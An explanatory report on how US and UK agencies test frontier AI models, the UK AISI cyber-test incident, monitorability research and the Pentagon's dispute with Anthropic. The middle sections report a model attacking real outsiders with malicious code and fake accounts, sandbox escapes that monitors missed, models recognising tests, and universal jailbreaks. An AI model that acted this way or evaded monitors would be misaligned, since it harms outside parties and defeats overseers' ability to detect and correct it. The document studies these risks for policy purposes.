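| What officials may want to know | What they can learn by testing a model that a developer supplies |
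|---|---|
| Can it help with a nuclear, biological or cyber attack? | A direct answer for that version, within the limits of the testers' skill and time |
| Would the version on sale refuse to help? | A direct answer, if they also test it with its usual safeguards |
| Does the developer have a stronger model? | Nothing, unless the developer offers that one too |
| How fast is the developer's research moving? | A rough trend from one supplied model to the next |
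| Are the developer's forecasts sound? | A check after the fact, once the predicted models exist |

Even the direct answers have weaknesses. Officials have to trust that the copy in the secure facility is as capable as the one the company uses, and faults in the version of o1 that OpenAI supplied had already shown that the two can differ by accident. CAISI can compare a released model with the public service, but it has no such check for a model that exists only inside the company. A model may also behave differently if it detects signs of a test.

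CAISI has tested some unreleased models. This matters more as developers become more willing to keep powerful systems off the market. In 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities, and instead used it for defensive cybersecurity with a limited set of partners. A testing schedule tied to public launches could miss such a model. NIST did not name the unreleased models that CAISI had tested, and nothing in its announcement suggests that CAISI could demand access to one or had a full list of what each developer was training.

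Research speed is even harder to observe from outside. A test can show that a model is able to write training code or design an experiment, but not how many copies a developer has working on its next model or what those copies have achieved.

The tests also mostly do not cover forecasts, though testers can later check whether a forecast was right. The Princeton essay quotes an October 2024 statement in which Anthropic recalled warning a year earlier that models might pose real cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks within two to three years. Anthropic now thought those risks were substantially closer. The NNSA was testing Claude at the time and could compare the statement with its own nuclear results. Those results were secret, so everyone else had to decide whether to believe Anthropic without seeing them.

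Developers control most access to their models. Participation is voluntary, so a company can decline a test, choose which version to supply, or send it so late that testers have only a few days. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), officials were not blocking releases under the May agreements, though their reviews could shape how and when models reached the public. Political pressure would make it awkward to ignore a serious warning, but only for companies that want good relations with Washington.

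Developers have commercial reasons to take part. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) quotes Ronald Lewis, who works on security governance at the software firm Black Duck, as saying that participation signals responsibility and stimulates demand for security products. Some developers also want to sell to the departments that test them. Anthropic cited the nuclear classifier as a past project when it set out its hopes for wider work with the Energy Department. This gives both sides a reason to describe their collaboration as a success, though it doesn't mean that NNSA scientists tested Claude leniently. Outsiders can't see the results they would need to check either point.

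The government has also been an unreliable partner. CAISI has no permanent legal standing, so an administration could reorganise or close it without asking Congress. In 2026 it lost a director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic and had also worked at OpenAI, and SecureWorld reports that White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. Few people outside the leading developers have hands-on experience of frontier models, so a rule against hiring from those companies would make CAISI more dependent on what the companies chose to explain.

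The dispute behind Burns's removal also put the nuclear tests at risk. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. CAISI's renegotiated agreement with Anthropic survived. The NNSA's spokesperson did not say whether the agency's own scientists could keep testing Claude, although people outside the government could still use it.

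## Britain's AI Security Institute and its published findings, 2023 to 2026

Britain tests frontier models through the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a civilian research body that works with the intelligence agencies but publishes much of what it finds. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, during an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which officials had built over the previous four months, and kept the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth.

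### Purpose and place in government

The science department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (DSIT, 2023) set out the reasons for a state body to test AI models. Most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Ministers also argued that only governments could test for dangers to national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. They hoped the institute could also act as a "trusted intermediary", since competition law and worries about intellectual property limited what companies told each other.

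The founding paper gave UK AISI no power over developers. Companies would share information voluntarily, and UK AISI would not regulate them, declare any model safe or take responsibility for a decision to release one.

AISI's remit at first included harms to society. In one early study, testers gave a chatbot the profile of a teenager interested in French and history and asked it to recommend a career. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) reports that the chatbot suggested diplomacy 93 percent of the time if the parents were affluent and 13 percent if they were not. On 14 February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. It told AISI to concentrate on serious threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and to leave out bias and freedom of speech. AISI's work in 2026 was still broader than its new name suggests,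 and included studies of how chatbots persuade people and how humans might lose control of AI.

UK AISI has also moved closer to the prime minister. In November 2026 the government's website listed it as part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, though UK AISI's own site still placed it in the science department. Until September 2026 Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she was giving up both full-time jobs for personal reasons but would remain at the institute as vice-chair.

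### Links with GCHQ and the defence agencies

GCHQ is Britain's signals intelligence agency, roughly equivalent to the NSA, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is its public-facing arm. When UK AISI was founded, it took over the taskforce's advisory board. According to the UK government, the board's members came from fields ranging from national security to computer science. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that the NCSC and defence science agencies work closely with UK AISI to monitor developments and address cyber threats. In March 2026 UK AISI and the NCSC published joint work on how defenders can use frontier AI.

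Officials describe UK AISI's links with the intelligence agencies only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell how often GCHQ supplies secret data for tests, or which results go to the agencies but are never published. UK AISI vets its staff, but its job advertisements have asked for a basic check for most posts and a higher clearance only for some. Many of its researchers can therefore work on a commercial model without being cleared to read the intelligence that makes a particular weakness worrying.

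### How it gets models before release

At Bletchley, leading developers and several governments agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models. The agreement was a statement of intent, and UK AISI still depends on it and on arrangements with individual companies, such as a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. UK AISI had tested its first unreleased model by early 2024. Later that year, it and its American counterpart, now CAISI, jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

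The terms of access are mostly unpublished. They would need to cover how long testers have, which version they get and what they may reveal. Across the industry, some outside evaluators have had no access before release, some less than a week and some more than 20 working days. A longer period lets testers design new tests and repeat the ones that went wrong, but it takes up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a launch. UK AISI's results show that some developers give the institute a model with its safeguards switched off, as they do for CAISI.

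UK AISI cannot test every model, so it chooses which to test by estimating how dangerous they might be, based partly on the computing power used to train them. It can test models with public weights without permission, so a company cannot prevent the results from being published by declining to take part. In 2026 it found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

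### What it publishes and who decides

Under the 2024 policy, UK AISI keeps the details of its test methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model to pass. It promises to publish "a select portion" of the results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. The policy implies that UK AISI chooses which results to publish, but doesn't specify whether a developer can object to a finding or ask for changes.

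Private evaluators are sometimes clearer about how much control a developer had over their reports. In 2026 the research group METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. If UK AISI put a similar note on each report, readers could judge how free its testers had been.

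The institute's first results, in May 2024, identified the five models only by colours such as red and purple. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers could not tell whether the testers had the companies' latest versions. The institute now names most of the models it writes about, but in December 2026 it referred to the newest one only by the codename DERWENT and did not name its developer.

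AISI's broadest publication is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which first appeared in December 2025 and draws on two years of research into more than 30 systems. It makes no policy recommendations. Testers looked for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase, but they could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested.

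### The cyber tests of July 2026

UK AISI also disclosed a serious failure of its own. In a "capture the flag" test, a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. UK AISI left internet access on, because a real attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

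The team then reviewed 122 runs of the challenge by several models. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) relays their finding that in 10 of these runs a model acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept it, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

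These numbers come from a single challenge with an unusual setup, and UK AISI acknowledged that its own design choices partly enabled the behaviour. They don't measure how often Mythos 5 would attack a stranger in ordinary use. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. It resumed most of its testing at the end of September, with help from the NCSC, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

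On 23 October, UK AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test in simulated copies of the original setting. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it would say, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

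A model can therefore behave worse when it suspects it is being tested, because it may decide that nobody real will get hurt. The researchers advised evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning shows it thought the situation was simulated.

### Models that suspect a test

On 2 December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) described a wider problem with how developers oversee their models. They commonly use one AI system to check another's actions and the reasoning it writes down before acting, but the monitor can miss a dangerous plan if the model can work it out without writing it down. In May, UK AISI had predicted from 25 expert interviews and other research that this kind of oversight would weaken. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind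 the December report, found that some of the changes were coming faster than expected.

A Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes the main experiments. In one, researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had only solved problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

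In another test, models tried to escape from a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with 32 percent for DERWENT and less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all its runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

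In a separate pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This finding matters most for government testing. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's own audits used a stricter measure, checking inside the model for signs that awareness of a test shaped one of its choices. Such signs appeared in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and in 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

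If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, officials could miss frequent misbehavior. Suppose it misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 of 100 runs, only the other four can reveal the problem, and the chance that none of them does is about two in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). This is a worst case, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but a clean record alone can't rule it out.

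Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers repeated the July test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

Tests of ability are less distorted when a model suspects it is being tested. If a model finds a flaw in a power station's software, it has the skill whether or not it suspected a test. A low score is harder to interpret because the model might have held back, though testers can try to rule that out by retraining it to do its best. Most of the American classified tests measure ability, so this problem affects them less than it affects British work on how models behave.

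Keeping a test secret stops developers from training on the questions and models from memorising the answers, but a model can still recognise a test it has never seen from an artificial setting or inconsistent data. A series of questions about warheads on an isolated network may look more like a test than an ordinary office task does. An alternative is to watch how models behave in real use. OpenAI, for example, monitors its models during training and internal use, but the records belong to the company, so officials who relied on them would again depend on its account.

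### Access, candour and Parliament

UK AISI doesn't seem to have lost access to models by publishing its findings. It published the first report on the July incident on 4 August, naming Mythos 5, and Anthropic still gave it Mythos 5.2 to test before release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also made public unflattering details about the company. CAISI publishes much less and has pre-release agreements with five developers, but it discloses too little for anyone to tell whether secrecy has brought it better access.

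There is less evidence about how candid companies are. Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged that their newest models had become harder to monitor, which fits UK AISI's findings. But UK AISI doesn't publish a list of requests that companies refused, and a company that feared publication could choose not to mention a model it was using in-house. The codename DERWENT suggests that UK AISI sometimes accepts anonymity, perhaps as a condition of access.

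Parliament has heard about UK AISI's work fairly directly. Ministers presented its founding paper to Parliament, and the science secretary wrote to a House of Lords committee about it on launch day. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham answered questions on AI from the Liaison Committee, which consists of House of Commons committee chairs. The same day, the government published a four-page letter to him from UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports UK AISI's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

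Burnham also cited a UK AISI finding that AI systems' contribution to their own improvement had sped up sharply in recent months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (2026). Testing finished models reveals little about the pace of research inside a company, so this finding may rest partly on what developers told UK AISI. Members of Parliament would need to see the evidence to know whether it does.

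In this respect Parliament gets more from its government's testers than Congress does, because the 2024 US memorandum sent summaries of test results to the president. This advantage is limited to what UK AISI chooses to publish, and members of Parliament have no known right to see the rest. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can examine GCHQ's secret work, but its remit does not obviously cover a civilian research body. American legislators can also read the published reports, and most of the models in them are American.

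## Defence and intelligence agencies as classified customers, 2024 to 2026

American defence and intelligence agencies also buy the models that other parts of the government test. By the end of 2025 the Pentagon had agreements with four developers worth a combined total of up to $800 million. In early 2026 it expelled Anthropic, one of the four, after it refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. The lawsuits that followed put on record how a commercial model runs on a military network and how little its developer can see there.

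### How a model gets onto a classified network

As in the nuclear tests of Claude, a cloud company usually hosts the model, and a software firm often supplies the program that officials type into. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, a defence software company. The military could therefore use Claude under a contract with a company other than Anthropic.

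Officials have to approve the company, the computer system and the model. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That is more than twice the average wait for an engineer's Top Secret clearance. An official reviews the computer system's defences and accepts the remaining risk in writing, separately for each level of secrecy. In June 2025 Claude received approval for the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data, but work on a Secret network needs a further approval.

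The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and its cloud companies then test each new version of the model. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with earlier results and with answers written by people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to the department's feedback. The installed model is a fixed file that does not learn from its users. Anthropic cannot patch it, so it has to train a replacement, which goes through the tests again. This arrangement guards against tampering but can leave officials with an older model than the public has. When something breaks, only cleared engineers can examine the error log, because it may contain a classified prompt.

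Agencies also have to stop a model from spreading secrets inside the government. A model trained on all of an agency's files could reveal any of them to anyone who asked the right question. Most systems avoid this by keeping the documents outside the model, in a searchable library. When an analyst asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf, the software searches the reports that the analyst is allowed to read and passes the relevant passages to the model, which writes an answer. An analyst who works on Iraq gets nothing about spies in China, because the library for Iraq does not hold those reports. Many such systems erase the exchange when the session ends. German notes the immediate criticism that followed a report that the Pentagon was considering training models directly on secret data.

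The developer loses sight of its product once the model is behind this wall. The court order describes the difference for Claude Gov, the version Anthropic makes for national security agencies:

| | Claude on the public service | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | Anthropic can monitor them for misuse | Anthropic cannot see them |
| Safeguards while in use | Software detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes | Software records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read, and cannot intervene |
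| New versions | Anthropic decides | The department tests and approves each one |
| Shutting the model off | Anthropic can | Anthropic cannot |
| Limits on use | A usage policy backed by safeguards | A usage policy with no technical means of enforcement |

This description comes largely from sworn statements by Anthropic's staff. But the government, which runs the networks and had strong reason to contradict the statements, did not dispute them.

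### Contracts and deployments before the dispute

Agencies moved from isolated pilots to contracts with four rival developers in little more than a year:

| Date | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Microsoft put GPT-4 on a Top Secret cloud for intelligence agencies, cut off from the internet |
| November 2024 | Anthropic | Palantir and Amazon began offering Claude to defence and intelligence agencies on a Secret network |
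| January 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI and Los Alamos announced plans to install a reasoning model, which works through problems in steps, on the Venado supercomputer |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | The Pentagon began using Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | The Pentagon's AI office signed an agreement worth up to $200 million |
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, xAI | The same office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each |
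| December 2025 | Google | The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a chatbot service for all its staff, with Google's Gemini |

The $200 million figures are ceilings, and the Pentagon could spend much less. The Venado plan differed from the others because the computer belongs to a nuclear weapons laboratory. Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia were to share the model for their own research, so its users would be the people best able to judge its physics.

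GenAI.mil reached far more people than any classified system. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to log in and learn it, and more than a million did. But in April 2026 it was still a simple chatbot for unclassified work and could not search secret databases. For classified work, officials had few choices besides Claude. The military had been using Claude in connection with operations since 2024, according to an appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

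### Two limits on the use of Claude

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its public ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system would kill without a person making the decision. The department granted Anthropic its clearance and its $200 million agreement while both prohibitions were in force.

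In the autumn of 2025 the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil with Anthropic and asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

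The Pentagon answered that elected officials and the law should decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, recalled that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the military could call them in real time to request an exception. A commander would then have to phone a company in the middle of an operation. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in military decisions beyond the usage limits.

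Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, makes the Pentagon's case in general terms in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier reserving control over lawful military uses. That objection is a good reason to choose another supplier but a weaker reason to punish the first one. The courts later had to decide whether the Pentagon had simply changed suppliers or had punished the company.

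### The ultimatum and the ban

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits, treating it as essential to national security.

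Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and within days the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove the company's products.

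Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of that loss would have come from being cut off from other customers, since its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years.

An argument over surveillance and weapons interrupted the NNSA's work with Anthropic. According to the court record, the agency told its teams to pause work it funded that used Anthropic's models and issued stop-work orders to the company. The record does not specify whether those orders applied to the NNSA's classified nuclear tests of Claude.

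### Conflicting court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, it challenged the president's ban, Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors, and the designation under a 2010 procurement law. The appeals court in Washington heard its challenge to a separate designation under a 2018 law on supply chain security.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and denied it a chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He wrote that the company might disable Claude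 or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later dropped that argument and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version of Claude.

On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The district court could not reconcile this with a real fear of sabotage, which further weakened the government's case. But the court stressed that the department was free to stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means.

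The Washington judges were more deferential. In April they declined to suspend the other designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued presence in its systems as a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

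Both rulings can stand because they concern different measures, but the judges took different views of how far courts should examine a claim about national security. Judge Lin compared the official reasons with what officials were doing at the time and concluded that the reasons were a pretext. The Washington majority thought weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. Its approach makes it easier for a future secretary to exclude a developer on the basis of distrust.

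On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

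Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon work for now. When the first rulings split in April, MeriTalk reported that defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, and that other agencies could keep working with the company. The later rulings did not change this.

### The move to rival developers

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. These terms sounded much like those the Pentagon had just refused Anthropic. Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that soon leaked. Musk's xAI had accepted terms for classified work earlier that week. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks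 with a wider group that included Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's prohibitions can have different effects even if they are worded alike. Amodei objected that a clause barring surveillance "consistent with the law" adds nothing if the law already permits the surveillance. Anthropic meant its limits to apply even to lawful uses. Outsiders would need the full contracts to tell how far OpenAI's terms bind the military, and a developer that cannot see the prompts would have trouble discovering a breach of either kind of prohibition.

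Michael estimated in September that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its Claude work to other models and would move the rest by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven, Palantir's system for combining military intelligence and finding targets, had switched months earlier, and its users now had ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said they liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either.

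### NSPM-11's rules for vendors

President Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, made the Pentagon's position policy for defence and intelligence agencies generally. The White House blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Section 4(a) gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to change their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. They also had to close the gap between what the public can use and what national security staff can use.

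Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on. No company may materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. According to Anthropic's undisputed evidence, the company could not reach a Claude Gov model once it was installed, so Claude Gov already met the technical part of this rule. It is less clear whether a contractual ban on some uses would count as an ability to "prevent use". If so, section 2(c) rules out limits like Anthropic's; otherwise, it mainly prohibits hidden off switches.

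Under section 3(b), agencies must end contracts, to the maximum extent the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes work as a subcontractor, which is how Claude had reached many military users. An agency may end a contract for convenience, which normally means paying for work already done, or for default, which treats the company as having broken its obligations and can damage its chances of other contracts. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, interprets the clause as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The clause itself is less specific, so a developer cannot be sure how many refusals would count as a pattern.

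Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year where a relationship is necessary for national security. The memorandum suggests four grounds:

- urgent operational needs;
- arrangements for testing and evaluation;
- sharing of threat intelligence;
- other uses critical to a mission.

The testing and intelligence waivers allow for cases where the government needs to examine a model it refuses to buy, or to warn its developer about spies. But agencies don't have to create a waiver process. If they do, the agency head must personally report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days, and the section does not require a report to Congress. A laboratory that wanted to keep testing an excluded company's model would have to make its case again every year to officials who might still be angry at the company.

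In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials assess the memorandum. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, regards it as an attempt to gain leverage over a technology that the government "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". He points out that it does not settle whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress may decide which uses are off limits. He wants Congress to write the limits on surveillance into law. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, but asks how the country gains by losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

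Using several vendors gives the Pentagon a fallback if one of them refuses a use, goes bankrupt or falls behind. However, each new model needs its own tests, and a company new to classified work may wait a year or more for clearance. Using several vendors also gives officials little information about what developers keep in-house.

### What agencies learn by using a model

Daily use gives officials some knowledge of their own about the models. An intelligence analyst who uses a model on documents the developer has never seen finds out whether it misreads reports in Arabic or invents sources. The Pentagon's tests use prompts close to real work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its questions, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. Officials who use several models can also compare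 one developer's claims with another's product.

But this knowledge is limited to the installed version and the tools around it. One official told Vincent that work taking four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The official knew about this difference because of that private purchase. GenAI.mil did not let staff connect a model to their email or build agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of tasks by themselves. An agency that judged frontier AI by GenAI.mil would badly underestimate it.

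Michael's comparison of ChatGPT, Grok and Claude may well be accurate, but it was based on users' preferences rather than a test, and he had led the dispute with Anthropic and was defending the switch. He gave no error rates and did not say which versions the users had compared. A newer ChatGPT would probably beat an older Claude, whichever company was ahead.

Long use did not make the models less opaque to the government either. In May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and her colleague Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model. By then the department had been using Claude for about two years. Staff had seen how Claude responded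 to their prompts, but this could not rule out behaviour that nobody had yet triggered.

In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could change or disable Claude in the middle of an operation, although the department ran the systems that made this impossible. Perhaps nobody asked the engineers who knew how the deployment worked, or perhaps the memorandum was written to justify a decision already taken, as Judge Lin concluded. In either case, some part of the Pentagon knew how the deployment worked, but that knowledge did not shape the decision at the top.

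Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies about Claude Mythos, its most powerful new model, before making it available outside the company in April 2026. It later gave some government partners access. Officials could not have discovered that Mythos existed by using an installed Claude Gov model.

### Dependence and punishment

A government that relies on a developer's product may hesitate to act on bad news about it. The Pentagon depended on Anthropic. Michael said relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. When Hegseth banned Anthropic, he had to let it keep serving the military for up to six months. The 180-day deadline for removing its products passed at the start of September, and as of 10 September about a tenth of the classified work still had to move.

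But the dispute shows that this dependence has limits. During a war, the department was willing to give up a model it had praised, and it replaced most of it in about six months. It could do so because other developers had models of similar quality and accepted its terms. The department has largely stopped relying on Anthropic but still depends on a handful of private developers. Having several vendors would not help if they all refused the same use or withheld the same information.

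The other danger is that a buyer can punish a company for speaking frankly, and the evidence of this is more troubling. Michael's memorandum listed among its reasons Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a defence software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had assured the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, and the government identified no attempt to stop it. A developer that cannot see how customers use its model has few ways to find out except by asking. After March 2026, other developers had reason to think that the government could hold such questions against them.

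In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the measures against the company threatened open debate among the people best placed to understand the technology's "catastrophic misuse". Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published after the September ruling by CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, called the precedent troubling and warned of more uncertainty for contractors. These groups have an interest in protecting suppliers, but their fear is plausible because the punishment reached well beyond the contract in dispute.

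The designation, the harshest punishment any developer has received, did not visibly end Anthropic's cooperation with the government. About a month later, the company briefed the government on Mythos, and on 17 April Amodei had what the company described as productive talks at the White House about working together on the model. According to news reports that month, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos. Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI also remained in place.

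That offers only limited reassurance, because Anthropic is one of the strongest developers, earns most of its money elsewhere and had a model the government badly wanted. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might keep a worrying test result to itself, and no one outside would know. CAISI has some distance from such disputes because it sits in a civilian department and buys nothing from the companies it tests. The NNSA had less distance because the president's order also covered it, and it stopped work within days.

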